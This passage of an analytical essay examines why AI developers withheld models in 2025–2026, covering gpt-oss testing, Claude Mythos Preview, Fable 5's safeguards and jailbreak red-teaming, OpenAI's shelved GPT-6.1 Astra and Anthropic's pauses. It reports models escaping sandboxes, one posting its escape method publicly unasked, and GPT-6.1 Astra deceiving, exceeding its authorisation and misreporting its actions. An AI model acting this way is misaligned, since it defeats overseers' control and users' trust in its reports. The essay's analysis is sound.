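The biology version beat o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High, by one point on one of these tests and scored lower on the others. The hacking version improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. In simulated company networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A patient attacker might manage that offline, but so many attempts would be conspicuous on a live system. Most of the model's failures came from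 general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. The margin in biology was narrower than this conclusion suggests. METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC's testing team, pointed out that o3 had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI had been using and fell short only on finding errors in lab procedures. The model's rating therefore seemed to depend heavily on one kind of skill.

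METR was one of three outside reviewers, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including extra training data on faulty lab procedures. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. When METR asked what results would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it said its conclusions did not change.

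The tests are still much better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-2, when it searched forums for misuse. This time OpenAI itself tried to misuse the model, and it published the scores. But outsiders can't check whether the model came close to failing.

### Was Kimi K2 the real reason?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong open model, Kimi K2, a few hours before Altman's post. In the Hacker News discussion *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (martinald, 2025), one commenter wondered whether the timing was a coincidence, since OpenAI could not risk a "middle-of-the-pack" release. Another called safety tests for language models a marketing scheme. In the South China Morning Post, Phillips's *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* took the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese open models. The newspaper's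 owner, Alibaba, makes some of those models. On 30 July Willison (2025) listed that month's impressive Chinese models and suspected that OpenAI had delayed its own in "part" to beat them. Gizmodo repeated the rumour about Kimi K2, along with a rival claim from the AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin that OpenAI had found a serious problem just before the launch.

The published tests make it unlikely that OpenAI used the delay to build a better model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, finished analyzing the harmfully trained version of gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out. The larger model must therefore have existed in roughly its final form before the delay, although OpenAI could have improved it slightly afterward. OpenAI also made little attempt to show that it had beaten the Chinese models. The model card's main charts of general ability compare gpt-oss only with OpenAI's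 own models, while the Chinese models appear in the safety tests.

Those comparisons also show that OpenAI did some of the testing it had promised. Its staff compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 on biology, which they could hardly have done before 11 July. The 14-day limit on outside suggestions would also fit within the delay, but METR gives no dates for its review.

None of this rules out a commercial motive for the timing. OpenAI had planned to launch within days, so somebody there must have thought the model was nearly ready, and a study published in August can't show what changed their mind. The June postponement is evidence for both explanations. It shows that OpenAI would delay this model to improve it, but OpenAI also said so at the time, so it had less need for a false safety excuse a month later. Safety seems more likely to be the main reason, though Willison could still be right to suspect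 that competition was part of it.

Kimi K2's clearest effect was to make the release easier to defend. When SecureBio ran its tests, the strongest open model for comparison was DeepSeek R1, and the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for harm generally did better. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through OpenAI's work. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI would have had a weaker case if it had released gpt-oss on schedule. The comparison was also harder on gpt-oss because OpenAI had not trained the Chinese models for harm, and those models could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest.

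Wallace and colleagues themselves raised a problem with this reasoning. If each developer only has to show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level. They wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to address absolute risk, but the company keeps its exact position secret.

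### What the public delay told rivals

Competitors learned from Altman's announcement that OpenAI had been a week from launching an open model that it rated highly, and that they now had more time before it arrived. They learned much less about the danger, because Altman did not say which "high-risk areas" worried him. Several Chinese companies released models in the following weeks, though nothing suggests that the announcement hurried them.

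The delay is weak evidence of restraint because OpenAI lost little by it. OpenAI was going to give the model away, so it lost no direct sales in those 25 days, and it kept selling access to stronger models. During the delay it launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High capability in biology. Launching one while delaying the other was consistent, because OpenAI can monitor and cut off the users of a hosted product.

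The August documents were more informative. They showed other developers how to test a model before release by training it to do harm. They also showed that OpenAI gave considerable weight to what was already available when deciding whether to release a model, so a rival that published a stronger open model would make OpenAI more willing to publish its own.

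## Claude Mythos Preview: a model announced and kept from the public in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to sell to the public. It beat Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, at most tasks. The announcement was mainly about the model's ability to find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them.

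Anthropic wrote that the model, with almost no human guidance, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the makers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. It could release the document later and show that it had written it by April, without helping attackers in the meantime.

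Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Other developers also train their models in these skills, so Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and presented Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders. The chosen organisations could use the model only for cybersecurity, and many had already had access for several weeks. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software and promised a public report within 90 days.

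### A system card and a footnote

Anthropic published its 244-page *System Card* (2026) the same day. It was the company's first system card for a model it did not put on general sale. Signs of unusual ability during training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours testing how an early version behaved before letting staff use it widely from 24 February.

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably acted as its developers intended, but also thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads people up more dangerous mountains. In one test, an early version followed an instruction to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge, who was in a park when the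 unexpected email arrived. The model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

Anthropic attributed the hold largely to the model's hacking skill rather than to incidents like this. It added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In February, Anthropic had removed the policy's explicit references to pausing. Under the policy, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and AI that speeds up research, but hacking was not among the categories. The company rated the risk of catastrophe as low overall.

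The footnote supports the caution reading, because it means Anthropic gave up sales its own rules allowed. But it also means that no written rule set how long the hold would last, and that the policy did not cover the danger Anthropic considered serious enough to keep a model off the market. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of being late to publish the risk analysis that the policy did require. Anthropic counted 7 April as the day it deployed the model, although outside partners had been using it before then.

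### What independent testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides the best early evidence from outside the company. The 73 percent success rate already mentioned came from puzzles that each test a single skill. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation involving the computers that run industrial equipment.

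Nobody was defending these networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much better one that Glasswing partners received in April. In later testing, the April version got a stronger result, finishing the institute's industrial simulation in three of ten attempts.

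Mythos Preview had two versions, which helps explain the argument over how quickly OpenAI caught up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on sale by June, performed very close to the early version, and some people concluded that OpenAI had matched Anthropic's supposedly exceptional model within two months. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the tests used to compare them, so those tests could not show which was better. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, including newer and harder ones, into one index. It estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (likely range 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

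So a public model had probably caught up with the early version by June, but not with the one Anthropic was withholding. However, the index mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws it has already been told about. Epoch AI had no sufficiently hard test of how well models find flaws, so it looked at what software makers had found.

### What software makers found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave the most detailed account in *The zero-days are numbered*. It reported that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, while an earlier round with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla thought the new model was as capable as the best human researchers, but the model had found no flaw that such a researcher could not have found. The security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 an "extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*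 (2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the flaws as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually need several such flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla does not normally check whether each one would work in a real attack. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the April flaws. The others came from outside reports, other AI models and older methods.

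The new model doesn't explain the whole increase. Mozilla also credited its own engineers, who had built a system that runs a model on many files at once and has it test suspected flaws before reporting them. They had developed the system with Opus 4.6, which found many flaws, and could then simply switch to Mythos Preview. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Separating the effect of the model from that of the system would require running both models through the finished system with the same budget, and Mozilla did not publish such a comparison.

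The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience, which curl's founder describes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), a page of his blog posts. He signed up for access to Mythos Preview and waited for weeks, then accepted an offer from someone who already had access to scan the code for him. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

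Over eight to ten months, other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more security flaws. The founder called the hype about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He allowed that it might do better on other programs. Curl was a particularly hard test because its developers had checked it obsessively for decades and other AI tools had already found the easier bugs. But the result shows that on at least one important program, defenders could get most of the benefit without the model Anthropic was withholding.

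A test with weaker models suggests the same. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that a small model would have made the same discoveries. But many defenders, each searching a small part of the code with a cheap model, might have made some of them.

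Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had made public, and found 142 percent more than the 2025 average in April and 262 percent more in May. But Project Glasswing had funded a lot of searching with up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but was less certain of the advance in finding them, where the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

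### Why so few of the flaws got fixed

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 flaws and estimated that 6,202 were serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587, or about 91 percent, were real flaws and that 1,094, or 62 percent, were as serious as the model had estimated.

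These figures are good evidence that the model was finding real problems. But Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He thought the data looked suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic was withholding them under the industry's custom of giving software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Until the details came out, though, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's totals, and Schneier's different reaction in April suggests that he trusted Mozilla's evidence more.

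Schneier also noticed that software makers had fixed almost none of the flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public record, 0.8 percent of the findings listed. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Many of the rest may be minor or mistaken, so the 0.8 percent figure may exaggerate how many dangerous flaws remain open.

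Anthropic had said it was holding the model back to give defenders a head start. Companies like Mozilla, which could assign over 100 people to the work, used it well. Volunteer projects mostly lacked the time to take advantage of it, and curl's founder was still working through record numbers of reports in late May. Those reports came largely from researchers using other AI tools, which suggests that holding back one model gave such projects only limited relief.

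### Marketing, capacity or caution

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was Anthropic's main competitor, and critics had said much the same about it over GPT-2 and Voice Engine. OpenAI also seems to have taken the danger seriously, since it was paying for work on software flaws through its own programme, Daybreak.

The Batch made a more careful version of the argument. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified, but that warning the public about a model while withholding it closely followed OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and had "elements of a publicity stunt". It also argued that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting as long as Mythos Preview was ahead of its competitors, and that the company could build excitement while preparing a commercial version.

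In 2019, OpenAI described harms that people might one day cause with GPT-2, but no evidence emerged that they would. Anthropic could point to flaws that had existed for years and that other companies then fixed. Given that evidence, critics can't fairly say that Anthropic made up the danger, but they are partly right that it exaggerated. Its announcement gave the impression that one model had changed computer security, when curl's experience and Mozilla's own account show that other models were already changing it.

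Some people thought Anthropic had a commercial reason for holding the model back, a shortage of computing capacity. The Executive Brief relayed this theory. The best evidence for it came in June, when Anthropic released a public version and said that demand would be hard to predict and that subscribers would have the model at no extra cost for only two weeks. Mythos Preview, at two and a half times the price of the public version, was presumably more expensive to run, so Anthropic probably couldn't have served everyone in April. But the June release also shows that Anthropic could ration a model openly, by price and usage limits, without claiming that it was dangerous. A shortage of capacity would have made it easier to hold the model back, but would not have been the reason for doing so.

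Others pointed out that the partners included some of Anthropic's largest suppliers and customers, while the founder of curl waited weeks for access that never came. Partners could use Mythos Preview only for security work, which weakens this objection because they did not get a better coding assistant than their competitors had. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. Still, Anthropic chose who could protect themselves first, and large companies got in more easily.

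Defenders of the hold could point to the confirmed flaws and to the revenue that Anthropic gave up. The public version went on sale 15 weeks after staff began using the model on 24 February, which roughly fits Dario Amodei's claim of a four-month hold. But staff began with an early version, and a developer would normally need some of those weeks to finish and test a model before launch. Anthropic kept selling Opus models throughout, so the hold cost it less than the loss of a flagship product would suggest. It still lost revenue, probably a lot, but nobody outside the company can put a figure on it.

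### Fable 5 and the end of the hold

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. It released a successor in two forms, and within days the US government had intervened.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | Anthropic says that no company yet has safeguards strong enough for a public release |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale; Glasswing partners get Claude Mythos 5 |
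| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems check each conversation, and if a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic made the checks strict, accepting that they would catch harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside hackers invited by Anthropic to break the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets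 past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

The release supported the view that Anthropic had held the model back out of caution, since the company ended the hold on the condition it had set in April. The public still could not use the model's hacking skills, which were the reason for the hold. A company interested only in excitement would have had little reason to sell a version that blocked the skills that had made the model famous.

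The timing also gives sceptics some support. Anthropic said that nobody had strong enough safeguards, then released a model that relied on them only 18 days later. The gap is less suspicious given that Anthropic had said in May that it hoped to release such models in the near future, and later said that it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. But GPT-5.5 was already on sale by then, and Gary Marcus's "Scare, hype, release" fits the sequence of events as well as Anthropic's account does.

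The best evidence for the positioning interpretation was a safeguard that Anthropic had hidden. When customers asked Fable 5 for help with building advanced language models, Anthropic quietly made its answers worse. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up developers who might be less careful. Researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A day after the launch, Anthropic changed the policy so that Fable 5 would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* called the split between a public and a restricted version reasonable but objected to this limit even when disclosed, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing software.

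Anthropic gave a safety argument for limiting both hacking and AI research, but only the limit on AI research also protected it from competitors. That limit is therefore much weaker evidence of caution. Anthropic made matters worse by hiding it, since customers could not tell whether they were getting the product they had paid for.

### Ben Thompson's argument

The hidden limit was one of Ben Thompson's main examples when he argued in Stratechery in mid-June that Anthropic's safety beliefs and its commercial interests coincide. In his account, Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and then other developers, mostly Chinese, train cheaper models on their outputs and give them away. Thompson thinks the two companies therefore need to own the software people work in, because customers find that harder to replace than a model. He thinks they also need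 data on how people use their models, because it is the most valuable material for improving the next one.

Anthropic took steps in this direction with Fable 5 and justified them as safety measures. It began keeping data from all customers for 30 days, including business customers whose data it had promised not to store. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks and would not train on it. Thompson expected Anthropic to eventually find a safety reason to train on it.

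Thompson argues that Anthropic's justifications work because, to the company, "they aren't justifications". He thinks it sincerely believes that it alone takes the danger of superintelligence seriously enough. This belief helps it recruit researchers who want to work on powerful AI and feel they are doing so responsibly, whereas OpenAI spent years divided over its purpose and lost many people to Anthropic. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. He finds this more worrying in a company that is trying to build superintelligence, because people who are sure of their good intentions will excuse almost anything they do.

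If Thompson is right, there may be no answer to whether Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly out of caution or mainly for business reasons, since the two never conflicted. This is persuasive as a description of the company's culture, but it is hard to test, because almost any careful decision can be said to benefit a company in the long run, if only by improving its reputation. Thompson also predicted that Anthropic would restrict outside access to its models. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic did the opposite, giving developers full access through its programming interface while rationing the model in its own subscriptions, though developers also pay for everything they use.

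Cases in which safety and profit conflict are more informative. Anthropic admitted that it would lose some customer goodwill over the 30-day rule, but kept the rule. The hidden limit on AI research lasted about a day. Neither case clearly shows whether safety or profit came first, because the data could be valuable to Anthropic later and the company kept a visible form of the limit.

### The government order

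On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

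Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described, only verbally, a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in the company, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested its own and other companies' models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same flaws. It said every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

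The order was evidence against the simplest form of the hype reading, since officials who had been discussing the model with Anthropic for weeks evidently thought it could be dangerous. Ciaran Martin had observed that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity, but Anthropic spent two months warning publicly how dangerous such models were and then lost its best product for 19 days. Nobody has shown that the warnings caused the order, though they can't have reassured officials.

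Yet Anthropic's defence gave the sceptics a good argument. In April it had stressed how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models, and in June it argued that Fable 5 was no riskier than models already on sale. Both claims can be true, because Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. Thompson asked why a company that thought the technology so dangerous would fight a government for restricting it. Anthropic's answer was consistent, but any company would take the same position to get its product back. It said that it did want governments to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that recalling a model over one narrow workaround would stop every developer from releasing anything.

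Anthropic made concessions to bring Fable 5 back. It trained a new check that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power and staff for joint research. It also began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Commerce Department lifted its controls once Anthropic accepted these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

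These terms fit the positioning reading better than the order did. Anthropic came out of the dispute with closer ties to the officials who could shut it down and a leading role in writing a standard that other developers might have to meet. But Anthropic had not chosen the dispute, and the promises bound it first.

Competition soon had a more visible effect on who could use Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and charge for each use, but in July it announced that its more expensive plans would permanently include Fable 5, within limits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change mainly to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He argued that it had made the original plan untenable because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

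The restriction on hacking lasted longer. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, who have to apply and qualify, and moved Glasswing members into the level called Specialized Access. Six months after the announcement, anyone could buy a Mythos-class model, but Anthropic still decided who could use one for hacking, the use that had led it to withhold Mythos Preview.

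## OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's release pause, autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones). In most earlier cases, developers had worried about what people might do with a model. This time, OpenAI was worried about how the model behaved in normal use, and some of Anthropic's measures limited what the company itself did with its models.

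### The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

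Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray writes that Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

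"Deception" suggests an intention to mislead, but a false report matters even without one. If a user asks an AI agent to tidy one folder, and it deletes files in another and leaves this out of its summary, the user gets a false account whatever the reason for the omission. Overstepping and misreporting are also worse together, because a user who doesn't watch each step has to rely on the agent's report to find out that it overstepped, and GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it needed less watching.

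### A fault in the model's own conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic had held back GPT-2, Voice Engine and Claude Mythos Preview mainly because they feared misuse, which a developer can reduce by choosing its customers or blocking dangerous requests. Neither precaution helps much if the model goes beyond what it was allowed to do while carrying out a harmless request from a trusted customer.

The closest precedent is LaMDA, which Google held back partly because it gave false and offensive replies. But LaMDA could only generate replies, whereas OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to act on a user's behalf. A person can check a doubtful answer before acting on it, but may not learn of an unauthorised action until it is too late to reverse it.

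OpenAI's own staff could run into the same fault. Jain said the company wanted its model development to be safe inside OpenAI as well as after release. This was a practical concern, because in August 2026 OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from test environments that summer and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

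The decision was poor publicity for OpenAI. The company was admitting that its newest model was less trustworthy than the one it already sold, and a newspaper already had the story. The headline of Gangwar (2026) was *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*. Customers are more likely to take that as a warning about OpenAI's products than as a sign of their power.

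It is less clear that OpenAI sacrificed anything for safety. A company has good commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, since businesses would stop using it. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models a week before the cancellation. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so it probably lost several weeks of sales of an improved model. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch, but it doesn't show what the company would do about a fault that alarmed its safety staff and didn't bother customers.

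### Anthropic's four measures

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws to achieve this and lists what Anthropic had done voluntarily. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

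| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What it can still do | What ends the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November until at least January | Research better methods and use its existing models | Enough progress on security and alignment, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Use new models itself and sell those already released | Better misuse classifiers |
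| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Test the model and use it in restricted ways | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable | Use the new model for other work and do the same research with older ones | The passing of 14 days |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text before later stages shape it into an assistant. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Protecting the weights also matters whenever a model is held back, because someone who stole them could use the model even if its developer had not released it.

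Anthropic's release pause concerned misuse classifiers, automatic checks like those it had built for Claude Fable 5. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, and that the pause had delayed some launches.

News reports often confused these measures. Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. The title of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, did the same, although the article itself said that Anthropic had pushed back training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described the training delay, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the release pause. While training is delayed, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can misuse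 it, steal it or lose control of it. A pause on release leaves a finished model on the company's computers, where those risks remain.

### Withheld from the public, used by the developer

A company that withholds a finished model can still use it to write code, design experiments and prepare training data for the next one. If the next model is better at research, the company can build the one after that even faster. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes it as a spectrum, with AI systems writing code to filter data at one end and models building their successors without human involvement or understanding at the other. He thinks the latter may be possible soon and would be dangerous.

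Withholding a model from the public therefore needn't slow its developer down. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. A long hold could widen the developer's lead, because its researchers would have a tool that rivals couldn't buy. Outsiders would also know less about how fast the company was progressing. This was a small concern in 2019, because GPT-2 was no help in building GPT-3, but it had become a large one by November 2026. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats METR's assessment of how far AI had automated research inside Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away.

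In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) distinguishes between making developers wait to release a model outside the company, to use it internally, and to train the next checkpoint (a saved version of a model). annawang recommends delaying internal use. A developer would give an auditor a hash of each checkpoint's weights, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. annawang argues against also blocking further training, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better training methods would accumulate unused during the wait and could produce a sudden jump afterwards.

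Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower than that proposal. It covers only research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff could use a new model for ordinary programming or security work on its first day. The boundary will sometimes be hard to draw, since a tool that speeds up all of a company's programming also speeds up its research. The wait also applies only when Anthropic judges that a model "advances the frontier of capabilities". Amodei called the wait an experiment.

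### How much delay the measures buy

The day after the essay came out, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The group has a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research, which it uses to estimate how much a given measure would delay certain milestones if companies adopted it. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the estimates vary widely, and the group reports the median. The group treated Anthropic's delay as holding up one training run while research continued. During those six weeks, researchers can keep improving their methods with the help of existing models, so the run that begins in January should produce a better model than one begun in November, which would make up most of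 the lost time. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

Lifland estimates that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It has more effect than the longer training delay because it would apply to each new model. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

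Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Companies would continue their research with the best model that had finished its wait, which would be only slightly worse than the newest one. Amodei had written in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Their result shows what the forecasting model implies and isn't independent support for it.

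These estimates depend on how much current AI systems speed up research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is a great deal. If progress still depends heavily on each large training run, a six-week delay would set it back by more than three days. The group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

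The estimate of two to three days also measures the delay to dangerous capabilities, which Amodei did not promise. He wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment, and they may be well spent on that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But the estimate counts against his description of the delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic loses only a few days of progress, it gives up little of its position, though a later launch could still cost it sales.

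### Caution or safety-washing

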